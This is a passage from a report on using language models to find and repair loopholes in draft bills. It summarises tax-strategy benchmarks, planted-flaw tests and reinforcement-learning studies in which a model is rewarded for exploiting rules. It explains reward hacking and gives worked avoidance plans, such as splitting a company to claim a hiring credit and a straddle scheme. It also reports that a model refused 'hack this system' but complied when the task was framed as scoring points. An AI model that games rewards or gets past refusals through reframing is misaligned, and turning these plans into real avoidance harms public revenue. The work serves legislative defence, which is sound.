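A language model works from the bill's wording, so a team can start the day a draft arrives, without first translating it into code. The model can also propose steps that no programmer thought to list, such as forming a new company. However, its answer may be wrong or incomplete even if it reads well.

### What goes into the prompt

"Find the loopholes in this bill" is a poor prompt because it doesn't specify who is looking for a loophole or what that person hopes to gain. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) notes that even a creative tax adviser needs to know the client's goals and circumstances and which laws might apply. A prompt for the example bill could include these parts.

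| Part | Contents for the example bill |
|---|---|
| Text | "A company with fewer than 50 employees on December 31 receives $2,000 for each employee it hired that year." |
| Surrounding law | Rules on who is an employee, how to claim credits, and when several companies with one owner count as one |
| Purpose statement | Help small companies add jobs; companies with 50 or more employees deliberately get nothing |
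| Adversary | An adviser who sells lawful plans to employers |
| Goal | The largest payment for the client without adding a job |
| Starting facts | The client has 120 employees in October and doesn't plan to hire |
| Form of the answer | Numbered steps, each with the clause it relies on |

The goal in the prompt is the reverse of the bill's purpose statement. The sponsors want small companies to add jobs, so an adversary wants to get the money without adding jobs or without being small. If the prompt asked only for the largest payment, the model might advise a small client to hire more people, which is what the sponsors hope for.

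The loopholes the model can find depend on the starting facts. The 50-employee limit matters a great deal to a company with 47 or 120 workers but not to a bakery with 12, so the team should run the same prompt for companies of several sizes.

Numbered steps let a lawyer check the plan one piece at a time. When the model names a clause, the lawyer can also look for it in the file and catch invented law. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* describes a similar precaution, in which the researchers told their model to base its answers on the Greek laws in the prompt. Even with these precautions, a model can misread a real clause.

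### A company of 120 workers

A good answer to this prompt would be a plan to split the company.

| Step | Clause it relies on |
|---|---|
| 1. The owner forms three new companies | "A company": the bill doesn't treat companies with the same owner as one |
| 2. In November, each new company hires 40 of the 120 workers | "each employee it hired that year": the bill doesn't require a new job |
| 3. Each company still has 40 workers at the end of the year | "fewer than 50 employees on December 31" |
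| 4. Each company claims $80,000 | "$2,000 for each employee" |

The owner collects $240,000 while the same 120 people do the same work. The owner needs at least three companies, because two companies of 60 would both be over the limit. Because the bill has no cap, a company with 10,000 workers could split into 205 companies and claim $20 million. The largest payments would go to the large employers that the sponsors meant to exclude. An owner could also repeat the plan every year with new companies.

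A lawyer checking the plan would probably start with step 2, because the bill doesn't settle whether a transferred worker has been "hired". The printer's merger raised the same question during coding. Next, the lawyer would look for a rule that treats companies under common control as one employer. American tax law has such rules for several employer credits, but each covers only the credits that Congress has tied to it, and the example bill mentions none of them. If the team leaves these rules out of the file, the model can't determine whether one of them blocks the plan.

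The program written earlier for the example bill would pay $80,000 three times without reporting an error, because it processes one company at a time. A search for profitable plans would also miss the split if its only actions were hiring, dismissing and rehiring. Once a model has suggested the split, the team can add "form a company" to the list of actions and search for variations.

### Changing the role, the wording and the model

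A second role can lead to a different plan. Suppose the adversary is a staffing agency whose client is a factory with 60 workers, 15 of them hired this year. The agency could move 11 workers onto its own payroll on December 30 and lease them back to the factory. The factory would then have 49 employees on the day they are counted and could claim $30,000. Whether the plan works depends on the employment rules in the file, since the law may still count leased workers as the factory's own.

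The wording of the request also matters. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o detected a known inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompting strategies. It recommends using models only to translate the statute into a form that logic software can check for inconsistencies. A team that relies on prompting should ask the same question in several ways and use models from different companies.

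These repetitions produce many versions of the same plan. Liu and colleagues trained a model to look for loopholes and told the people checking its results to compare how two loopholes work and ignore differences in phrasing. By that standard, splitting a company into three and moving its workers into three sister companies are the same loophole.

### The Shelter Check strategies

Some of the best evidence on whether models can invent such plans comes from a project that began as a proposal. Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek (2022), in *Shelter Check*, explored how AI could find tax-minimization strategies in the law so that Congress or the Treasury could shut them down. The name compares the software to a spell checker, according to AIwire's *AI Experts Aim to Combat Tax Loopholes Costing Billions* (2023). Congress, the IRS or a court could run it on a proposed law or ruling. Some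 models would read the raw text of existing and proposed tax law while others tried combinations of facts and provisions, according to Route Fifty's *AI project targets hidden tax shelters* (2023). The researchers considered it too expensive to code all of tax law by hand.

To test models on this task, Blair-Stanek and colleagues assembled 36 known tax strategies. They took 29 from the IRS's public registry of suspect transactions, four from court decisions, one from an IRS news release, and two from publicized flaws in the 2017 tax law. Public descriptions leave out details a taxpayer would need, so an expert had to reconstruct every strategy. Each took at least nine hours, for a total of at least 324 hours, in a field where many lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour.

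Each file contains the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's starting facts, the goals and the steps. In one strategy, a foreign person owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. The goal is to let an American taxpayer claim the $80 loss while the foreigner keeps property rights worth as much as the asset. The foreigner puts the asset into a trust, and a later step gives the American a power over part of the trust. The researchers classify 21 of the 36 strategies as "legal cleverness", including many that depend on the exact wording of the law. The others postpone tax or shift income to somebody who pays less tax.

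The researchers blanked out one step of a strategy and asked a model to fill it in, repeating this for 144 steps with OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, as a weaker baseline, Llama 3.3. At best, a model earned top grades on slightly more than half of the steps. Claude, Gemini and o3 did better when shown one solved example, but somewhat worse with two than with one.

The descriptions of these strategies are public, so they were almost certainly in the models' training data. But the researchers conclude from the modest scores that the models had memorized little. The grading may have understated what the models can do, because a step that worked but differed in meaning from the original could not earn the top grade.

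The from-scratch test is closer to what a drafting team would do. The model received the legal texts, the starting facts and the goals, but no steps. A tax expert graded each answer from 0 to 3, and gave a 3 to any plan that worked legally and commercially, even if it looked nothing like the known one. This grading takes a lot of legal research, so the researchers tested only two models, both from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview earned a 3 on 11 of the 36 strategies and averaged 1.47. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a 3 on 7 and averaged 1.23. With so few strategies, the gap between the models could be due to chance.

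Together the models produced 18 working plans in 72 attempts, so an expert would have had to reject or repair three of every four. The conditions were also favorable, because every prompt contained the provisions that a known strategy uses, with irrelevant passages cut, and facts under which at least one plan was possible. A team testing a new bill doesn't know whether it contains a loophole.

### A strategy that nobody had described

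One of o1-preview's 11 successes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which pools money from several participants and passes its gains and losses to them for tax purposes. It also uses a straddle, a pair of bets in which one side, or leg, gains whatever the other loses. In an invented example, the taxpayer owns 80 percent of a fund worth $1,000, and the fund holds a straddle with one leg down $100 and the other up $100.

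| Step | Fund | Taxpayer | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The fund disposes of the losing leg | −$100 | −$80 | −$20 |
| 2. The others put in $3,000, which cuts the taxpayer's share to 20 percent | | | |
| 3. Later that year, the fund disposes of the winning leg | +$100 | +$20 | +$80 |
| Total for the year | $0 | −$60 | +$60 |

The fund breaks even, yet the taxpayer has a $60 loss to set against other income. Congress restricted straddles in section 1092 of the tax code, which delays a loss on one leg while the other leg still has an untaxed gain. The fund disposes of both legs in the same year, so no untaxed gain remains at year-end. The other participants have to report $60 of gain, so the group comes out ahead only if they pay tax at a lower rate than the taxpayer.

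The researchers searched court decisions, IRS documents and other sources for this strategy and found nothing. The prompt helped, since it came from a known strategy that also involves common trust funds and straddles. The IRS might still defeat the plan under the economic substance doctrine. Even so, the model had combined existing provisions in a way that nobody had published, and testing a new bill requires that ability.

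The three researchers described the result in a November 2025 article in the journal Tax Notes, which TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) excerpts. They recall predicting in 2022 that AI would produce tax strategies from the text of tax law alone, without internal IRS data or hand-coded rules.

### Flaws planted in statutes

Sadler and Sherburn tested a different skill. In the experiment where lawyers planted faults in real statutes, a model had to find a specific flaw in a long text, without any client or goal. The nine puzzles used laws from Australia, Britain, India and Brazil, according to Diakopoulos (2026), whose *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* summarizes the 2026 journal version. Subjects included food safety, copyright, telecommunications and citizenship.

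The prompt told each model to act as a reviewer for Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills. The model received the original law and the altered one, and had to identify serious failures, gaps or loopholes before the law took effect. It had to ignore typographical errors and explain why each problem mattered. Another AI model then compared the answer with the lawyer's. In a check on 25 answers that lawyers had graded, its judgments matched theirs every time.

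Each model attempted every puzzle 10 or 30 times. The table gives the published scores and the number of correct answers they imply.

| Model | Correct answers | Score | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 of 90 | 10.0% | ±13.5 |
| o3 | 6 of 90 | 6.7% | ±9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 270 | 5.2% | ±5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 of 270 | 3.3% | ±3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 90 | 2.2% | ±3.4 |
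| o4-mini | 5 of 270 | 1.9% | ±2.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's true rate could be anything from zero to about 23 percent. The margin is wider than the roughly 6 points that 90 unrelated attempts would give, because the attempts cover only nine puzzles and a model that can solve a puzzle will often solve it again. The ranking of the six models therefore means little. Sadler and Sherburn expected lawyers to do much better but give no score for lawyers on the same puzzles.

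Four of the nine puzzles were never solved by any model. Detection rates for the other five ranged from 3 to 30 percent, so it can help to repeat a prompt. If a model finds a flaw in 3 percent of attempts, 30 independent attempts have about a 60 percent chance of finding it at least once. At 30 percent, ten attempts have a 97 percent chance. Someone must then pick out the correct answer from many wrong ones, and repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the model can't find.

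The test used abridged statutes, so the models had less to read than a reviewer of the full act would. Having the original text beside the altered one should also have helped them, because the flaw had to be somewhere in the differences. Reviewers can make the same comparison for a bill that amends an existing act, but not for a bill on a new subject.

The models couldn't search the internet for court decisions and commentary, which Diakopoulos assumes would help any model do much better. Sadler and Sherburn ruled out searching because the puzzles altered real laws, and a model that searched could have spotted the changes. They suggest writing a new bill with planted flaws, so that models could search without finding the answer. Drafters testing their own bill can already let models search without that risk.

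Each puzzle also had only one accepted answer, so a model that missed the planted flaw but found a real one elsewhere in the statute scored zero, even though a drafter would want to know about that flaw. The scores therefore probably understate how often models find something useful.

### Void rules in Germany

In *Legal exploits may emerge at scale* (October 2026), Ringe and Folkerts reported flaws in German law that they had found with language models. Nobody had planted these flaws, and as far as Ringe and Folkerts knew, nobody had recorded them before.

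The case study concerns regulations, which the German government issues under powers that parliament has given it by statute. The constitution requires each regulation to cite the statutory provision it rests on, and any part that the cited provision doesn't cover is void. The models could therefore check each regulation for the same narrow problem, a rule that the cited provision doesn't authorize.

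In July 2026 the government amended its regulation on occupational diseases, adding a sentence that makes an expert council's working papers confidential. According to Ringe and Folkerts, the power to make that rule comes from subsection (1a) of a section in the Social Code, but the amendment cites only subsection (1). The rule may therefore be void, and someone who wants the papers could argue that no valid rule keeps them secret.

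Ringe and Folkerts set out the amended regulation, the amending regulation and the statute together, so a German lawyer can check the claim without relying on the model. The government could argue that citing subsection (1) was enough, because subsection (1a) itself refers to "the regulation under subsection 1". Ringe and Folkerts acknowledge that courts resolve most such flaws through interpretation.

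A void rule isn't a loophole in the strict sense, because the person who benefits shows that the rule never applied rather than complying with it. But a review of the draft could have caught this flaw, and adding one reference to the amendment's opening line would have fixed it.

They reported a "substantial number" of flaws but published only those, including three void regulations, that they believed could be exploited without serious harm. The published examples show that models can find real weaknesses in current law, but not how many of the models' reports were wrong or how many similar flaws the models missed. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, judges the work to be in its early stages but expects more of it.

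### What newer models can do

The tax expert graded plans from 2024 models, and the missing-step and planted-fault tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Neither team appears to have published a rerun on late-2026 models. The old scores are therefore a poor guide to what a legislature would get today, and are probably too low.

Models have become much better at some other legal tasks, such as writing the kind of tax-form programs that Han and colleagues tested in October 2026. But preparing a tax return means calculating the tax from known facts, whereas an adviser looking for a loophole starts with the tax the client would like to pay and searches for facts that would produce it. Each return also has one correct result, while nobody has a list of the loopholes in a new bill to check a model's answers against.

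*TaxPraBen* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, comes closer to the adviser's task. Models propose tax plans for companies and calculate what each plan would save, which the paper ranks among its most demanding tests. Models also read articles about tax risks and list the dangers. Some caught the main risks but missed the secondary ones, a serious weakness in a tool for checking bills. At least one of the models tested, Baidu's ERNIE 3.5, was already years old.

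The German work may be a better sign of current ability, since the flaw in the occupational diseases regulation didn't exist before July 2026, but the work has no score.

A legislature can test a current model itself by planting faults in a copy of its own bill and checking whether the model finds them. In the planted-fault experiment, Claude Opus 4 cost $93 for 90 attempts, or about a dollar each, and the smaller o4-mini cost about seven cents an attempt. Reviewing the answers would cost much more. If a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour spent just 15 minutes on each of 90 answers, the review would cost $22,500.

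## Training a model against the rules and repairing them

Reinforcement learning changes a language model between attempts. The model writes several plans, a program scores them, and the training makes the model more likely to write plans like those that scored well. Prompting doesn't change the model, so its hundredth answer is on average no better than its first. AI companies use reinforcement learning for tasks such as coding, where a computer can grade the result.

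A model trained this way learns to produce whatever scores well, even if its developers wanted something else. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests may write code that passes them without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. A company that splits itself in three to collect a hiring credit exploits a law in much the same way. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues reported what happens when a set of rules determines the score.

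### How the training works

The researchers built 72 simulated settings, which they named SocioHack.

| Settings | Number | Where the rules come from |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | 32 | Real rules without their later fixes, on subjects such as share sales by company insiders, airline tickets and drug patents |
| Synthetic | 20 | Rules that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote around a planted loophole, following a human example, and that people then revised |
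| Fictional | 20 | The synthetic rules moved to invented worlds, such as a school of magic |

In each setting, the model receives the rules, its role, its task, and a list of what earns or loses points. In the airline setting it plays a traveler, who earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The prompt doesn't mention loopholes, and the model has no access to the real fixes or the workings of the simulator.

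The simulator is a second language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It compares each plan with a fixed list of actions, notes which ones the plan contains, works out their effects from written instructions, and adds up the points. The training then turns the points into a reward:

*R = η + q*

Here *η* is 0.5 for a plan that obeys the rules and 1 for one that also beats the best score so far, and *q* is the plan's rank among the valid plans in its batch, on a scale from 0 to 1. A plan that breaks a rule gets no reward.

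Suppose that under the example bill, which pays $2,000 per hire, the best plan so far for a bakery with 12 employees earned $6,000, and the model now writes four more plans.

| Plan | Credit over two years | *η* | *q* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire three people, dismiss them on December 30, rehire them in January | $12,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hire three people | $6,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hire two people | $4,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
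| Claim for five people who don't exist | None | 0 | None | 0 |

The average reward is 0.875. Training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely and plans with below-average rewards less likely, so the model moves strongly toward winter rehiring and only slightly toward ordinary hiring. The formula does not include the bill's purpose.

After each round, Gemini writes a repair for every successful exploit and adds it to the rules in the next prompt. For the bakery, it might add that a worker who returns within 60 days is not a new hire. The old plan then earns nothing, and the model being trained has to find another one. In the main experiment, that model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, wrote six plans per round for ten rounds, or 60 plans per setting.

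### What the trained model found

Liu and colleagues compared the training with three methods that were allowed the same number of plans but left the model unchanged. Repeated sampling asks for all the plans at once. Prompting with repairs includes the growing list of repairs in each new prompt. Evolutionary search combines and alters the best plans. Gemini then judged whether each plan exploited a weakness that one of the known fixes closes.

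| Method | Historical fixes found | Synthetic fixes found | Fictional fixes found | Historical plans that match a known fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 61% | 52% | 52% | 91% |
| Repeated sampling | 54% | 44% | 61% | 84% |
| Prompting with repairs | 43% | 46% | 51% | 79% |
| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% | 79% |

The last column measures precision, the share of plans that targeted a weakness somebody had already fixed. A precision of 91 percent therefore doesn't mean that 91 percent of the plans would work. The remaining plans could be new loopholes or nonsense. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers counted 13 percent of the historical plans and about a third of the others as novel. Gemini rated the feasibility of the trained model's plans at an average of 2.8 out of 4 in the historical settings but only 1.9 in the fictional ones, so many of the novel plans may not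 be usable.

A single plan can also match many fixes. One airline plan advised travelers to buy a cheaper ticket that connects through their real destination and skip the last leg, carry only hand luggage, and keep frequent flyer accounts off such bookings. Gemini matched it to nine of the ten known fixes. The advice about accounts helps travelers avoid detection rather than comply with the airline's rules.

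The most striking result came from the drug-patent setting, where the repairs produced in training followed the order of the real reforms. The setting is based on the Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984, which governs how cheaper copies of drugs reach the American market. A patent suit by the original maker can delay approval of a copy for 30 months, and companies used to obtain several of these delays in a row.

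| Order | Repair in the simulation | Real reform |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | Only one 30-month delay for each copy | Congress enacted it in 2003 |
| Next | Limits on settlements in which the original maker pays a rival to stay off the market | The Supreme Court opened such settlements to antitrust challenges in 2013 |
| Later | Limits on extra protection for reformulated drugs, on lawsuits per drug, and on moving patients to a new version before a copy arrives | Bills that Congress had not passed |

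Liu and colleagues describe this order as a tendency rather than a guarantee. It comes from one setting, and the model may have started with the most profitable or most written-about abuses. The later repairs weren't new, since lawmakers had already put them into bills.

### Does this carry over to a real bill?

The historical loopholes are public, so the model may have remembered some of them. The first successful plan in each setting already matched 44 percent of the known fixes on average, probably before training had changed the model much. In the synthetic and fictional settings, where the model could not have read about the loopholes, training did no better than the best simpler method. It tied with evolutionary search in the synthetic settings and trailed repeated sampling by more than eight points in the fictional ones.

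A model trained only on the historical settings found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than a model trained directly on them, so it may have learned something general about exploiting rules. However, this figure comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, so it overstates the advantage a team could count on.

Gemini served as simulator, repairer and judge, so a mistake it made in one role could recur in the others. The researchers checked some of its work against human judgment. Two annotators compared plans with fixes and agreed on 83 of 100 pairs. After a third person settled the rest, Gemini agreed with the result on 93 of the 100. In a separate check, people accepted Gemini's reading of a plan's actions in 115 of 128 judgments. The trained model's base version correctly predicted which of two plans the simulator would prefer only 54 percent of the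 time, so the trained model probably wasn't just exploiting Gemini's preferences. None of these checks involved a lawyer deciding whether a plan would survive in court.

The fixed list of actions matters most for a new bill, because the team testing it doesn't know in advance which loopholes it contains, as people who built a historical setting did. If the team's list leaves out a step that a plan needs, that step earns no points, and the training steers the model away from a loophole it had already found.

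A legislature should probably begin with repeated sampling, which found 54 percent of the historical fixes without any training. It also works with the strongest commercial models, whose owners seldom let outsiders train them this way. Liu and colleagues trained only models with openly available weights. The four they tried besides Qwen3-30B found between 46 and 52 percent of the historical fixes. Training may still be worth the trouble for a bill that the team has already turned into code, because the code can calculate the credit and replace part of the simulator.

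Some side results are useful even to drafters who never train a model. The model often refused when the researchers asked it to "hack this system," but almost never when the task was to score points. The trained model flagged only 37 percent of its own finds as exploitative when asked to judge them. It mostly missed vague procedures and conflicts between rules, which human readers also overlook. A drafting team therefore needs someone other than the model to sort the results.

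The researchers also multiplied all the penalties in the historical settings by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them, presumably because a plan that obeys the rules doesn't incur the penalty. Raising the fine in a bill therefore doesn't replace closing the gap. Changes to the training itself didn't stop the search either. In three settings, the most effective change, which made the model's answers less varied, cut the share of fixes found from 70 to 57 percent.

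### What happened to the repairs

To see whether the loopholes would run out, Liu and colleagues continued the training for 100 rounds in five of the historical settings.

| Setting | Loopholes found | Repairs added | Round with the best score (counting from 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing rules | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
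| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

The model kept finding new loopholes until the end of training, although most scores peaked early. In the drug-patent and credit-card settings, later plans often used the same exploit, adjusted to fit the wording of the repairs. The researchers explain that many repairs prohibited the visible form of an exploit without addressing its mechanism.

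A repair to the example bill might deny the credit for anyone "dismissed on December 30 and rehired in January." A bakery could then dismiss its baker on December 29, rehire the baker in January, and still claim the credit. Adding more dates would not close the loophole, because the bill pays for each hiring whether or not the company has added a job.

The repairs had some effect. In the last round, one in six airline plans still obeyed all the rules, and none did in the other four settings. That could mean few loopholes remained, or that the rules had become so restrictive that hardly any plan could satisfy them. The experiment can't show which, because it didn't test whether an honest company could still comply with 58 repairs, as a drafting team needs to do.

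### Repairing the example bill

The worst plan found so far is the one in which an owner with 120 workers moves them into three new companies and collects $240,000. An obvious repair is to add a sentence:

*Companies count as one company if the same person owns more than half of each.*

The team should then retest the whole bill, in this order:

1. **Old plans.** The three companies now count as one company with 120 workers and get nothing. The winter rehiring plan still pays, so it stays on the list of problems.
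2. **Honest companies.** A bakery that hires three people still gets $6,000. But somebody who owns a café with 30 workers and a garage with 25 now gets nothing for either, and the sponsors have to decide whether they accept that.
3. **The code.** The program for the bill handles one company at a time, so the coder has to rewrite it to handle groups and find out who owns each company.
4. **A new search.** Language models attack the repaired text from the beginning, with no hint about the previous plan.

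The new search finds a variation in which nobody owns more than half of more than one company. Three managers each form their own company, hire 40 of the 120 workers, and sell the same work back to their old employer. Each company claims $80,000, and the managers pass part of it on to their old employer through lower prices. The owner gives up some control, so the plan is less attractive than the original, but it complies with the repaired bill.

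Britain's Employment Allowance lets employers pay less National Insurance, a payroll tax, and the law restricts claims by connected companies. Organizers of temporary work responded by setting up "mini-umbrella" companies, each employing a few workers under a separate director. Tax Policy Associates' *The outrageous £50m tax scheme that was KC-approved* (2023) describes a business that split itself among 10,000 companies and used social media to recruit people in the Philippines as their supposed owners. A senior barrister had written an opinion supporting the scheme. According to Tax Policy Associates (2023), another opinion on such companies took two paragraphs to dismiss the question of whether they were connected.

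HMRC, the British tax authority, treated the mini-umbrella companies as fraud because they only pretended to be independent, so they weren't a loophole in the strict sense. ICAS's *Test case on mini umbrella fraud heard at FTT*, from the Scottish accountants' institute, counts 28,493 of them and reports that a tribunal upheld the refusal of the allowance in 2024. According to RSM UK's *Clarity on when HMRC can cancel a trader's VAT registration*, the companies were under the organizers' "dominant influence." The managers in the example bill really own their companies, so a test of influence might not catch them. If they secretly took orders from the old owner, they would be committing evasion too.

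### Another narrow rule or a broad one

The ownership rule blocks one way of moving workers between companies. The team could write a second narrow rule that applies to the move itself:

*A worker whose job a company takes over from another business does not count as hired.*

Or it could write a broad rule, such as *a company gets no credit for arrangements whose main purpose is to obtain the credit.* Britain's *National Insurance Contributions Act 2014* has a rule of this kind for the Employment Allowance. It excludes arrangements, including informal understandings, if getting the allowance is "one of the main purposes." The Act also covers employers who shift their liabilities from one tax year to another to benefit. HMRC's *National Insurance Manual* tells officials to refuse the allowance to an employer who qualified through such arrangements.

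Copied into the example bill, the wording would cause a problem. The sponsors want companies to hire people because of the credit, and a bakery that takes on a third baker for that reason has made an arrangement mainly to obtain it. The broad rule therefore has to refer to the bill's purpose:

*A company gets no credit for arrangements whose main purpose is to obtain the credit without adding a job.*

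The table compares the three rules, each added to the bill separately. The last column assumes that officials can prove the purpose.

| Case | Ownership rule | Job-transfer rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner splits 120 workers among three new companies | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Three managers own the new companies | $240,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Managers buy a 40-worker division because they want to run it | $80,000 | Nothing | $80,000 |
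| A bakery dismisses and rehires its baker every winter to claim again | $2,000 a year | $2,000 a year | $2,000 once |
| A beach café closes every winter and rehires its cook in spring | $2,000 a year | $2,000 a year | $2,000 a year |

Only the broad rule stops the bakery from claiming the credit, although nobody wrote it with bakeries in mind. It still allows payments to the beach café and to the managers who buy a division, because neither acted to get the credit. In both cases the government pays even though no new job is created. A payroll office can check the facts that the job-transfer rule depends on, but the broad rule requires somebody to establish why a company acted.

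Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule means before people act, and officials or courts decide what a standard means afterward. The distinction is separate from how detailed a law is. "Fewer than 50 employees" is a very simple rule, while a standard can run to several pages. Writing a rule usually costs more, because lawmakers must work out the answers in advance. A standard costs more each time a company needs advice or an official decides a claim, so rules are better for situations that arise often.

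Suppose the job-transfer rule costs $100,000 to write and test, plus $100 for each claim it affects. The broad rule costs $10,000 to write, plus $1,000 in advice and official time for each of the same claims. The narrow rule is cheaper if the number of claims, *n*, satisfies

*100,000 + 100n < 10,000 + 1,000n*

which is true for more than 100 claims. These amounts are invented, but a team could estimate real ones.

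Loopholes complicate the estimate because a law can change how often a situation arises, as the tax scholar David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Few businesses today divide their workforce among companies owned by their managers, so counting current cases would suggest leaving the matter to a standard. Once the government pays $240,000 for the arrangement, it could become common. If lawmakers respond with another rule, advisers look for the next rare arrangement that the rules favor too much. Weisbach concluded that standards can keep a tax law simpler than rules that try to anticipate every arrangement. The 58 repairs in the drug-patent simulation illustrate his concern, and language models make rare arrangements easier to find.

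The standard has drawbacks too. Honest owners can't be sure how officials will see their reasons, and advisers can prepare a file of respectable business reasons for a plan that exists only for the money. Enforcement is also slow. Six Pump Court, the barristers' chambers of HMRC's lead counsel, reports in *Upper Tribunal dismisses Appeal in landmark labour market tax fraud case* (2025) that an HMRC officer noticed the mini-umbrella companies in 2019 and the appeal ended in July 2025. By then more than 18,000 companies were appealing.

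For the example bill, the best combination is probably the job-transfer rule for ordinary cases and the broad rule as a backup for arrangements nobody has foreseen. The team should still list every plan that only the broad rule stops. If a plan on that list would be easy to copy and expensive for the government, it should get its own narrow rule.

### When to stop

The search for loopholes never ended on its own in the simulated runs, so the team should agree on a stopping point before starting.

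A loophole matters little if using it costs at least as much as it earns, and a repair can bring that about by changing the payment. Suppose the sponsors cap the credit at $10,000 per company and every extra company costs $10,000 a year to run. Splitting a company then gains nothing, whoever owns the parts, so the cap doesn't depend on a definition of ownership that advisers can work around. However, it also cuts the credit for a small company that adds 20 jobs from $40,000 to $10,000. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that exploitation continues unless a repair changes what the rules reward.

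Testing can also stop after several rounds without a new mechanism. Small variations on a known plan shouldn't restart the count. Ten rounds is a reasonable number, because ten independent attempts almost always catch a flaw that a model finds in 30 percent of attempts. After that, changing the model or the adversary is more useful than running another round.

The team should also reject a repair that would take more from companies the sponsors want to help than it would save.

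The legislative calendar limits how late a team can make repairs, because every repair needs a full retest. A hurried fix can open a new loophole, as happened when the 2017 conferees let business owners qualify for a deduction through property alone. If a retest takes three days, the team should make its final repair at least three days before the text is final. If a loophole turns up after that, the team can give the sponsors a short description and an estimated cost, and let them choose between delaying the vote and accepting the loss.

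## Telling real loopholes from false ones

A search that runs for many rounds with several models can leave a team with a hundred plans, most of which won't work. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked models for complete tax strategies, an expert gave top marks to only a quarter of them. Under the original Shelter Check proposal, in Tax Notes (2022), the drafters decide whether a reported strategy is serious enough to change the text. Somebody has to sort the list first, and it makes sense to start with the easiest checks.

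The table applies six checks to one plan in which an owner moves 120 workers into three new companies and collects $240,000 under the unrepaired example bill.

| Check | Result for the plan |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the quoted text exist? | Yes. The bill contains the words "each employee it hired that year" |
| 2. Does each step follow? | Only if a worker who moves to a new company has been "hired" |
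| 3. Does another law block it? | Apparently not. Existing rules on companies with one owner cover other credits |
| 4. Would a court or an anti-avoidance rule defeat it? | Possibly. A judge could treat the three companies as one |
| 5. Is it practical? | Yes, if moving a worker costs less than the $2,000 credit |
| 6. How much is at stake? | $240,000 for each owner who does it |

### Quotations, steps and other laws

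If the plan quotes the bill or a law in the prompt, a program can check the quotation by searching that text for the exact words. Good models now seldom invent statutes. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, reports that the 13 proprietary models made up few or no sections when they could search the statute book.

Court decisions are harder to check, because a plan may cite a ruling that isn't in the file. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models write legal documents. The best model, from 2024, invented a case or gave it another case's name in 1.2 percent of its case citations, compared with 6.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. AI can help check citations, but not reliably. An agent built on GPT-5 found 84 percent of the planted citation errors, but only 41 percent of the passages it flagged contained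 one. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 63 percent, and 76 percent of its flags were right.

Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the free database that the agents searched. *Who Checks the Citations?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds of the genuine citations that the database lacked. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same texts against two versions of a national legal registry produced ten weeks apart. The share of citations that appeared to be invented fell from 15–21 percent to about 1 percent or less. If a program can't find a citation, it is therefore worth checking a better database before discarding the plan.

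Even a genuine quotation may not support the step of a loophole plan that relies on it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York court decisions and 3,396 claims about them. The best model judged 97 percent of the claims correctly. On average, the models accepted 4.3 percent of the claims that a decision contradicted, but 15.4 percent of those it didn't address. The second kind of mistake matters more here, because loophole plans often depend on a question the text leaves open, such as whether a transferred worker has been "hired," and a model may treat that question as settled.

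All seven models were wrong on only eight claims, so the paper suggests combining models. A simple majority vote wouldn't help much, though, because more than half of the models were wrong on 158 claims (4.7 percent), while the best model alone was wrong on about 3 percent. A team would do better to have several models check each step and send a lawyer the steps where the models disagree.

The third check is the hardest to automate, because the law that blocks a plan may not be in the file. One approach is to have another model act as the government's lawyer and search all current law for a provision that blocks the plan. The team also has to make sure the model reads the right version of each law. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models legal texts with subtle changes, such as a different effective date or a wider exception. The models tended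 to trust the altered text even when it conflicted with what they had learned in training, and larger models did so more.

### Arguable and correct

A plan is correct if a court would uphold it. It is arguable if a lawyer can give a respectable legal reason for it, even if it would probably lose. American tax law has a similar standard, called "reasonable basis." A taxpayer who has a reasonable basis for a position and discloses it to the IRS can often avoid penalties, even if the position turns out to be wrong.

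An apparent loophole may not hold up in court. An expert gave o1-preview's new straddle strategy the top grade for working legally on the texts supplied, but its discoverers later called it "probably a loser in court," according to TaxProf Blog.

An arguable plan can still cost the government revenue because most claims never reach a court. Suppose the owner of the three companies has only a 20 percent chance of winning in court, and officials examine one claim in ten. The owner then has a 92 percent chance of keeping the money (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), so the plan is worth about $221,000 before legal fees. Disclosing the plan would make an examination more likely, but even if officials examined half of all claims, the plan would be worth $144,000. An owner who loses and owes no penalty only has to return the money with interest.

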